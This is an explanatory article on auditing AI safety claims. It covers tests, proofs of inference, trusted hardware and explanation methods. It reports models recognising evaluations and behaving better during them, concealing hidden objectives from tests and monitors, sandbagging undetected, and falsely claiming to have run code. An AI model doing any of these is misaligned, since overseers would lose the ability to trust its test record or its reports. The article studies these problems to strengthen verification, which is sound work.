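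Developers commonly look for evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this count between safety tests and real traffic for the language model Beam. It finds similar levels except on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). But the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 did not always mention such awareness. Apollo Research, quoted in Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness accounted for part of the low deception rate of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

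More realistic tests should help, but only up to a point. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model that knew enough about how it is likely to be used could therefore suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the setting.

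### What recognition does to each kind of claim

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of them and never fails those, but behaves normally in the rest. The chance of a failure in any one test falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*), so the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If the model recognises 90% of 30,000 tests, only 3,000 are informative, and the auditor can claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the clean record sets no limit on failures in real use.

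Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it schemes in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence indicates a differential of −20 percentage points, the rate in real use would be 25%, so the claim can be false even though the test result seemed to support it. This problem affects existence claims least, because a model that did something in a test can do it at least under those conditions.

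Averaging more tests doesn't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Over an equal mixture of the two conditions, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in all real use scores 50%, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both. The auditor has to measure the conditions separately, by repeating the same tasks in a setting that resembles real use. If nobody can construct such a setting, Vishwarupe and colleagues would classify the claim as undetermined.

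### What an auditor's prior knowledge adds

The company running a model can also substitute different answers for the model's own during a test. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, asked whether an auditor could use existing knowledge of the task to detect this. Their auditor examines a classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people. The auditor checks whether the groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, and whether an honest company could plausibly have given those answers.

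The second check is useless if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, because it can then choose answers that are both fair and plausible, whatever its real system does. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore propose that the auditor keep a private collection of cases with known correct answers. A company with an unfair system has to alter some of its real answers to look fair, and these changes may add errors. If the errors exceed a threshold, the auditor concludes that the company has manipulated the audit.

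This method works best when honest systems make few mistakes, because the auditor can then set a strict limit on errors. In simulated audits of systems that judged whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the amount of unfairness a company could hide shrank to zero as the auditor used more cases. In audits of systems that predicted employment from US census data, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 cases. The method also fails if the correct answers in the auditor's collection favour both groups equally. A company that alters its answers to look fair then moves them closer to the correct ones, so it does not raise its error count.

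An auditor can check some claims about a language model against a private set of correct answers, such as arithmetic problems with known solutions or loan applications with known outcomes. For many other claims the auditor has no such set, including claims about what an agent would do if it had a hidden objective and believed that nobody was watching.

### Two models with the same test record

The central difficulty in Seth and Sankarapu's *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) is that a model with a hidden objective can suppress it during tests and leave the same test record as a model without one. More tests of the same kind don't help, because both models will pass them.

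Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If a model with no hidden objective and a model that conceals one perfectly would both certainly produce a clean record, that record does not change the odds between them. It does count against a third possibility, a model that has a hidden objective but fails to conceal it. Behavioural tests can therefore reduce the overall probability of a hidden objective, but they cannot distinguish a perfectly concealed one from none at all.

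*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a related result about abilities, describing each model by the inputs it can tell apart. A model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can ignore any extra ones and reply exactly as the weaker model would, so an evaluator who sees only the replies can't tell which model produced them. The weaker model can't always imitate the stronger one, because it must give the same answer to any two inputs it can't distinguish and will fail any test in which they need different answers. Behaviour alone can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but to show that it lacks one, an evaluator must assume that the model is cooperating.

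The proof shows that perfect imitation is possible in principle, but not whether any real model could work out the required replies. An imperfect imitator would behave differently from its target, though the evaluator might mistake it for some other honest model. To identify it as an imitator, the evaluator needs an independent idea of how honest weak models behave, much as the auditor needed the classifier's private answers.

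Some evidence suggests that current models can conceal abilities when instructed to. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests, without its monitors detecting it. The company wrote, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". These experiments tested what the model can do on request, so they do not show that it sandbags of its own accord.

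### Retraining as a test

Seth and Sankarapu's argument and Mahran's proof apply to evidence from a model's replies, but an auditor who can also train the model has another option. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. One model in each pair had a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, that appeared only when its instructions indicated nobody would review its replies. The other always behaved properly. The researchers tried ten known methods of drawing out hidden behaviour, with 100 replies per method from each model, and could not tell the two models in each pair apart.

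They then trained both models in each pair on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, without the instructions that triggered it, and let only a small random fraction of the parameters change. When 5% of the parameters could change, the model that already had the behaviour learned to show it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. When too few could change, neither model learned anything, and when too many could, both learned the behaviour and the difference shrank.

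The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had used a large automated search to find prompts that made a bigger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, claim to have run code that it had not run. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each behaviour and divided its score after limited training by its score after full training. When the limited training used 5% of the parameters, this ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both of the others.

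An auditor can use this method without knowing the trigger or reading the model's internals, but must already suspect a particular behaviour to write examples of it. The auditor also needs a comparison, either with a similar model believed to be clean or with behaviours the model is believed to lack. Kane and colleagues have not tried the method in a realistic audit or on a model that resists the training. The method can therefore strengthen or weaken a claim that a model lacks one named behaviour, but it cannot establish that the model has no hidden objective, because that claim also covers behaviours nobody has thought to name.

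### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, argue that governments have begun to rely on claims of this kind. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim. They call relying on such claims fragile assurance. A fragile claim may still be true. The claim "This model has no hidden objective" is fragile under the second criterion if only clean test results support it, even if anyone can repeat the tests.

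The audit gap is the distance between the level of access implied by the evidence a law or guideline accepts and the level that independent verifiers can currently obtain. Seth and Sankarapu place both on a five-step scale that runs from behavioural (black-box) access through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box access to checks by the state itself. They colour-coded 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and one vetoed bill. Green means that verifiers already have the access they need, amber that special access arrangements could close the gap, and red that verifiers would need access that nobody currently provides at scale. They rated sixteen instruments amber, three red, and one part green and part amber, and gave one no colour.

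This coding requires much judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge. They based what verifiers can obtain on the access routinely given to four outside evaluators under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They report that changing the most debatable amber codes would not alter their overall finding.

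The colours also do not follow from the stated definition, under which an instrument that assumes only behavioural access, which verifiers have, should be green. Most instruments with that code are amber. California's SB-53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act have the same access code, but the first is red and the second amber. The difference seems to come from the claims that Seth and Sankarapu think each law presupposes. They list SB-53's explicit requirements as a transparency report and incident reporting, then infer that developers must be able to establish the absence of dangerous properties. They concede that many instruments may deliberately regulate a developer's procedures instead of requiring proof about the model. The coding is therefore best read as an interpretation of what these laws need to work, and the argument about identical test records does not depend on it.

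Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws separate claims that tests can settle from claims about hidden properties, and add evidence from models' internals for the latter. But their proposed pilot accepts only claims that a model reliably does something in a specified context, such as refusing detailed requests for help with biological weapons. It excludes standalone assertions that no one can test on new cases. If evidence from internals proves unreliable, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

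### Permission for a use

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that an authority should give permission for a specific use of a model. They argue that understanding the model's internals is unnecessary for this where somebody can check the outputs independently, and insufficient because a well-understood system can still operate outside its intended purpose, with nobody monitoring it and no way for affected people to appeal.

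Konrad and colleagues give two reasons for focusing on uses. The first is that a model's abilities vary sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Permission to use AI for "consulting" would have covered both the tasks it helped with and the one it made worse. The second reason is that societies already license experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon can practise without being able to explain how her own mind works, but she must pass examinations, work within a defined role, and face review, lawsuits and the possible loss of her licence.

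Their proposed standard, Verification Coverage, has six components.

| Component | Question for a particular use |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose? |
| Verifier strength | Can somebody check the outputs by proof, observation or institutional review? |
| Monitoring maturity | Would the operator detect failures and gradual changes after release? |
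| Accountability clarity | Which named party is responsible? |
| Contestability | Can affected people obtain reasons and appeal? |
| Revocation readiness | What would trigger withdrawal, and who would decide? |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so excellent testing can't make up for a missing appeal procedure. If the overall score is 1, the authority can consider granting permission, but a 0 on any required component blocks permission.

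This rule is demanding. Konrad and colleagues rated existing arrangements in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component, and every field had at least one low rating. Medicine's low rating was for monitoring. A review they cite found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included plans for a forward-looking study after release. If a low rating counts as 0, operators in all five fields would have to do more than current arrangements require.

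### What happens to absence claims

Konrad and colleagues consider the objection that only examining a model's internals can reveal a deceptive objective. They agree that internals are plausibly the most direct source of evidence, but deny that permission should always depend on examining them. In support, they cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well the model's output reflected them. They conclude that knowing what a model represents does not guarantee control over what it does.

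That finding is relevant to whether understanding a model is enough to make it safe. But an absence claim concerns detection, which would be no less useful if correction worked poorly. Their standard doesn't fill this gap either. Verifier strength measures whether somebody can check a system's outputs, so a model with a concealed objective could score 1 on all six components as long as its outputs were acceptable. The proposal sets absence claims aside and assesses whether a given use would remain tolerable if something were wrong with the model.

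For many uses this is the better question. A hospital that uses a model only to flag possible fractures, with a radiologist checking every image, can limit the damage from an unknown fault without proving that the model has no faults. Monitoring shows how a model behaves in real use, so there is no need to assume that tests resemble it. New incidents can also change an earlier judgement. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

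The approach is weaker where a failure is hard to see or impossible to undo. Monitors rely largely on behaviour, and a model that can recognise a test might also recognise a monitor. Revoking permission after a failure only prevents later ones, which is little help if an agent controlling a power grid or a company's servers can do irreversible harm the first time it fails. An authority that can't verify that a harmful behaviour is absent can still refuse permission or restrict what the agent can do. Konrad and colleagues would refuse autonomous use where there is no plausible way to check outputs, but their six components contain no rule for a system whose outputs look fine until it fails seriously.

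## Can a claim be checked while the model stays secret?

An authority that relies on test results to settle a claim or permit a use needs to know that the results came from the model in question. An auditor who held the weights could run the test again, but developers rarely hand them over, so the auditor has to trust the developer's report or its interface. Two technologies can remove much of the need for that trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular result, without revealing anything else about the model. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that runs the model and signs a certificate saying which program it ran.

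### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) described an early method for proving that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated performance or fairness score. Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 92% of a set of questions correctly. The proof goes as follows.

1. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from the commitment, and the developer can't later substitute other weights that match it.
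2. The auditor sends the questions and the scoring rule.
3. The developer runs the model on the questions and calculates the score.
4. The developer writes the whole calculation as a set of equations and constructs a proof that it knows weights which match the commitment and satisfy every equation.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the questions and the score.

Let *W* be the weights, *r* a random number that helps to hide them, *c* the commitment, and *f*<sub>*W*</sub>(*x*) the model's answer to question *x*. The developer proves that there exist *W* and *r* such that

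*c* = Commit(*W*, *r*) and Score(*f*<sub>*W*</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *f*<sub>*W*</sub>(*x*<sub>*m*</sub>)) = 0.92.

The auditor knows *c*, the questions and the score, but never learns *W* or *r*.

The developer has to commit to a model before seeing the questions, or it could train a model on the answers and commit to that one. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the auditor should also supply the random numbers. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the test until it got a good score.

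A proof of this kind also prevents the deception in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, where the developer secretly used a different input, because the statement it proves includes the auditor's questions.

### How the auditor avoids redoing the work

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how many current systems check these sums with a method called the sumcheck protocol. It reduces a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms to *n* short rounds of questions and answers. The developer claims that

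Σ *g*(*b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *v*,

where the sum runs over every combination of zeros and ones, and *g* is a polynomial whose values at those combinations are the terms. All the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime.

In the first round, the developer adds up the terms over every variable except *b*<sub>1</sub> and sends the auditor the result, a polynomial *g*<sub>1</sub> in one variable. The auditor checks that *g*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(1) = *v* and then picks a random number *r*<sub>1</sub>. The developer must then show that the remaining sum, with *r*<sub>1</sub> in place of *b*<sub>1</sub>, equals *g*<sub>1</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub>). Each round halves the number of terms. After *n* rounds, a single value of *g* is left, and the developer proves that it agrees with the committed data. Zero-knowledge versions mask the messages so that the auditor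 learns nothing about the weights from them.

A developer who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial in at least one round. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so comparing them at a random number will almost certainly reveal the difference. If there are *q* possible random numbers, a false total passes all *n* rounds with probability at most *nd*/*q*. For a sum of about a billion terms (*n* = 30), with *d* = 2 and 256-bit numbers, that is roughly one in 10<sup>75</sup>.

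Some steps in a language model, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities, are hard to write as sums and products. For these steps, the developer commits in advance to a table of all valid input-output pairs, then proves that every pair used in the computation appears in the table.

### What the proofs cost

Reuel and colleagues cite South's paper and a 2024 paper by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues as preliminary work, and warn that larger models would need much faster methods. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (additional training) for a model with 7 billion parameters used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fitted on one processor only because the software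 handled the layers one at a time.

Proofs were still very slow in late 2025. *DiFR* (2025) reported that the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Each pass yields one new token, so proving a 2,000-token reply one pass at a time would take more than 18 days. Newer systems avoid much of the repetition by proving a whole reply at once.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hardware |
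|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 graphics processor |
| ZKTorch (2025) | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | Not stated |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | Server without a graphics processor |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 graphics processor |
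| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | One H100 graphics processor |

The systems differ in security level, numerical precision and length of text, so the table shows the scale of progress but doesn't rank them. The consultancy noze examined Attestable's announcement in *Cryptographic proofs over inference* and found that, as of 12 August, the company had neither named its proof system nor released anything that would let others repeat the benchmark.

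FlashProve, the system with the largest model in the table, comes from Anthropic and collaborators at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It benefits from the design of Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally. Only one earlier system had proved this model's output, and it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, compared with about nine seconds for FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but the developer does this once and can reuse the commitment for roughly 16 million requests.

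At these speeds, a developer could prove the results of a fairly large test. The email company in the previous section needed 30,000 clean tests to support a failure rate below one in 10,000. If each took 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove them all in a little over three days. The proofs would occupy more than 500 gigabytes. Checking them one at a time, at 17 seconds each, would take about six days, though the auditor could check many at once. An agent's real tasks often involve far more text and would require correspondingly more computation.

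Developers can also prove some claims about training. *zkLLMPoT* describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed training objective on inputs the auditor chooses. In its experiments, the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, only 8.3 times as long as for a model 104 times smaller. But this proof doesn't show which data produced the model. To show that, the developer has to prove the training steps themselves, and Xia and colleagues report that proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it.

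An auditor also has to trust the software that checks the proof. FlashProve presents one version of its checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proves that this version accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean description and the everyday code, and that nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A fault in that program could not make a correct checker accept a false statement, but it might leak information about the weights.

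### Matching the audited model to the one in use

An audit report can include the commitment to the model that the auditor tested. If the company later attaches proofs to its replies, a user can check that the tested weights produced each reply. *NanoZK*, another proof system for language models, explicitly has the user compare the commitment with the model's announced identity before accepting a reply. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants at that workshop on AI verification thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

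A company is unlikely to prove every reply if each proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as the reply. It could instead agree to prove a random sample, chosen after it has sent the replies. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7 to 10% to its computation. If the company had used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, requesting proof of 300 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of exposing this, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05. Sampling works only if the everyday service and the proof system use the same arithmetic. Proof systems commonly convert a model's numbers to a simpler format first, so an auditor who tested the original model would have tested a slightly different model from the one in the proof.

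FlashProve's commitment also covers only the weights. Changes to a model's hidden instructions, like those that altered Grok's behaviour in 2025, would leave the commitment unchanged. To rule out such changes, the company would also have to commit to its instructions and filters, and prove that it had used them.

### Certificates from trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment uses protected hardware in place of the mathematics. When a program starts in the protected area, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs a certificate containing it, a step called attestation. An auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one made from the published source code. The developer can then send encrypted weights into the protected area, and the auditor can send a test. The program returns the score with a signature linking it to those weights and that test. Reuel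 and colleagues point out that an auditor could run any test on the weights this way. Even a probe that needs the model's activations could run inside the protected area without the auditor holding a copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends such hardware as one safeguard for remote audits that go beyond black-box access.

Reuel and colleagues describe a two-stage scheme for checking that the system people use is the one that was audited. In the first stage, the developer loads its complete system, including any processing before and after the model, into a group of protected machines. The auditor examines the system there, then requests a certificate from the machines that identifies the system, which goes into a public register. In the second stage, a user requests a certificate with each reply and compares it with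 the registered one. If the developer has changed any part of the system, the certificates don't match, and the user knows that nobody has audited the current version.

The scheme has practical difficulties. Developers change their systems more often than auditors examine them, so legitimate updates would also break the match. Users would need a simple signal, like a browser's warning about an insecure website. Reuel and colleagues worried about the overhead of running everything in protected hardware, but this now seems less serious. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, says that attestation is typically a one-time step at startup and adds no delay to individual requests, although encryption can slow some work. Commercial services already use the basic mechanism. At Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, a connection fails if the software's fingerprint doesn't match the approved values.

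A certificate shows which code started, but that code may be faulty. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) recounts two incidents from November 2026 at companies that run models in protected hardware. At Phala, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code through a control route with no password in widely used model-serving software. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out the missing password in August but overlooked the two further steps the attacker needed. The route existed to let operators update a model's weights, so a program with such a route could load different weights after startup while its original certificate still matched.

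Relying on hardware also requires the auditor to trust the chip maker, and noze notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protections. This matters in an audit because the machine may belong to the developer whose honesty is in question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of overseeing deployed AI systems, including ways of verifying which model is running, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system itself.

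### Statistical and sampled checks

An auditor who can accept less certainty can use methods that need less computation. Some need only the model's outputs. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, for example, compares a service's outputs with those of an authentic copy of its model. In other methods, the company sends a compact record of the model's activations with each reply, and someone who holds the weights recomputes the activations and compares the two. They rarely match exactly, because the same model gives slightly different results on different hardware. The auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a company could make small changes that stay within it.

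Other researchers keep the cryptographic commitment but check only parts of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the company commits to every intermediate value and then reveals those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, making the commitment took under six milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. The proofs are also faster to check, but each is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

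Such spot checks are good at finding widespread substitution but poor at finding small changes. In the simplest case, if a share *s* of the places an auditor might check is wrong, then *k* random checks miss every error with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When 10% of the places are wrong, 44 checks find an error 99% of the time, but when 0.1% are wrong, the same number of checks finds one only about 4% of the time. The lightweight method also reveals some of the model to the auditor, because its proofs contain the weights along the path. An auditor could collect more of the model by making more checks.

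### A proved score on a poor test

All these methods check what a model computed, but none shows that the test was a good one. A developer could prove that its model got a perfect score on a hundred easy questions, or on questions whose answers the model had memorised. If the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, the proof will be valid, but only for its behaviour during the test. A developer could also validly prove that a model has a clean test record when the model has a well-hidden objective. The auditor still has to choose questions that are relevant to the claim.

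A proved score can still be more useful than an ordinary one, because the developer can't have invented it or tested a different model. Anyone with the commitment can also confirm that two audits examined the same weights, so outsiders can build on the score.

### Proofs about every possible input

A zero-knowledge proof of a score covers only the questions the auditor asked. Formal verification aims for a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a property for every input in some range. This is becoming much easier for ordinary software. In May, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most commercial use. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties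 for 123 open-source software libraries. One of these proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

These proofs cover program code, and the Lean proofs for FlashProve cover its protocol. None covers the learned behaviour of a large model. Reuel and colleagues report that researchers have used formal methods to study small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but that these methods remain largely untested on advanced models and quickly become too complex as models grow. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> different 100-token prompts. Nobody can test them all, so a proof would have to account for billions of weights at once.

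Even if a method could handle a model's size, someone would have to state the property to be proved precisely. That can be done for "the program never reads outside its memory", but "the model never gives dangerous advice" depends on facts about the world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* discusses a proposal that laboratories formally verify that the DNA they synthesise is safe for humans. That proof would need a complete account of how DNA affects the body, which biology is nowhere near providing. The talk is more favourable to using AI to write verified software.

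### Proofs of correctly computed explanations

A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed an explanation by a stated procedure. *ExpProof* (Yadav et al., 2025) does this with versions of the explanation technique LIME. In the loan example, the bank commits to its model before deciding on the application. After rejecting it, the bank generates variations of the application from random numbers it didn't choose, runs the committed model on each, and fits a simple model to the results. It then gives the applicant the score for each factor, with a proof that it followed these steps.

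The proof stops the bank from inventing the scores, leaving out inconvenient variations, or explaining a different model from the one that made the decision. But it doesn't show that the procedure gives a faithful explanation. Suppose the bank's model rejects an application whenever exactly one of two warning signs is present. If the procedure weights all four combinations equally, the best straight-line fit gives both signs a score of zero, even though they alone determine the decision. The bank could still prove that it had computed both scores correctly.

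The bank could also prove how closely the simple model matched the real one, which in this case would show that the fit was useless. A good fit would be some evidence for the explanation, but only for the kinds of variation the procedure tried. Even then, two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

For a self-explanation, the stated procedure is to ask the model, so the developer only has to prove that the model wrote the text. For example, Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which didn't match the process inside the model. A proof could still establish that Claude wrote that explanation.

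## What do explanations add for an auditor who can only query the model?

A proof that a bank computed an explanation correctly does not show what an auditor gains from it. To separate that question from the risk of cheating, suppose that the bank answers queries with its real model and sends only explanations it has computed properly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees, so no single rule or coefficient accounts for a rejection. The bank could instead use LIME to score the influence of each factor, or give a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the decision.

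A hypothetical applicant earns £30,000 a year and owes £10,000. The bank's model scores the application at 0.46, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any classifier. After querying the model on variations of the input, LIME gives each variation a weight that falls with its distance from the original. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a linear one with few factors, by minimising

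Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where the sum runs over the variations *z*, *f*(*z*) is the real model's score and π(*z*) is the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original input and σ controls the size of the neighbourhood that counts. Here are seven queries about the loan, with *D* measured in steps of £5,000.

| Application | Score | Weight if σ = 1 | Weight if σ = 3 |
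|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Income £5,000 lower | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Income £5,000 higher | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Income £15,000 lower | 0.43 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| Income £15,000 higher | 0.79 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| Debts £5,000 lower | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Debts £5,000 higher | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

With σ = 1, the best linear fit adds 0.010 to the score for every extra £5,000 of income and subtracts 0.040 for every extra £5,000 of debt, so debt seems to matter four times as much. With σ = 3, the high score at an income of £45,000 carries more weight, so the figure for income rises to 0.049 while the one for debt stays at 0.040. Income now looks like the main factor, and the bank could honestly send the applicant either explanation.

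Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to this kind of setting. LIME requires a choice of neighbourhood, but nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation that choice is meant to control. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, and found that about a quarter had been unclear on how to choose a method's parameters and 44% had not known how to check an explanation's quality.

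In practice, LIME draws its variations at random and uses far more than seven. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in a timing test, which would make a single explanation expensive for an auditor who pays per query. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty, since another random draw can produce different scores. As the example of the two warning signs showed, a linear model may also fit the real model badly even close to the input.

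### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have needed to be different for them to get another decision. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. Ideally, the counterfactual changes as little as possible.

What counts as little depends on how one measures distance. Suppose that our applicant could get the loan either by earning £45,000 or by reducing the debts to £5,000. In pounds, the change in debt is smaller. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that the feature typically varies between people:

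*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>,

where *x* is the original application, *x*′ the altered one, and MAD<sub>*k*</sub> the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, a measure of its spread. If this is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debts, the change in income has a distance of 1.5 and the change in debts 2.5, so the income change is now the smaller one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may involve something they can't change.

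They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. When the distance measure ignored the features' different scales, one counterfactual called for a grade average of −1.6. Adjusting for scale kept the grades in a normal range. The researchers then asked what each student would have needed for an average predicted grade. For the Black students in their examples, the answer always included being white, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race.

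For the white students, counterfactuals for the same network left race unchanged. So a counterfactual that includes a feature shows that the feature can affect the decision, but omitting it doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. An auditor therefore can't verify a developer's claim that its model ignores race by pointing to counterfactuals that leave race out. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

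Still, a counterfactual is a definite claim that a given change to the input leads the model to a given decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual methods as among the few explanation methods with a precise, testable objective.

### Who computes the explanation

An auditor who runs LIME, or searches for a counterfactual by trial and error, uses only the model's answers to queries. The explanation is computed from those answers and some random numbers unrelated to the model, so it can't contain any information about the model that the answers didn't. Producing the explanation requires black-box access and gives the auditor no further access.

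The summary may still help a person notice a flaw in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether newsgroup posts were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An auditor would probably not have thought to test that word, but after seeing it in LIME's output, they can confirm that the classifier relies on it with a few queries that leave it out.

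A summary also discards information, sometimes including what the auditor needs. SHAP takes the difference between the model's score for one person and its average score for a reference group, and divides this difference among the person's features. If the model uses only income, SHAP assigns the whole difference to income. When an applicant's score equals the average, income therefore gets an importance of zero, even though it alone determines the score and a pay rise might reverse the decision.

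Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. They study methods, including SHAP, that assign importances which always add up to the full difference. When a model just adds up separate effects, these methods also give each feature the importance it would have alone. If the possible models include moderately complex neural networks, there are always two that give income the same importance although, near this applicant, the score rises with income in one and falls in the other. An auditor who sees only the importance can't tell which model the bank has. Whatever rule the auditor uses, the guaranteed chances of recognising a rising model and of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

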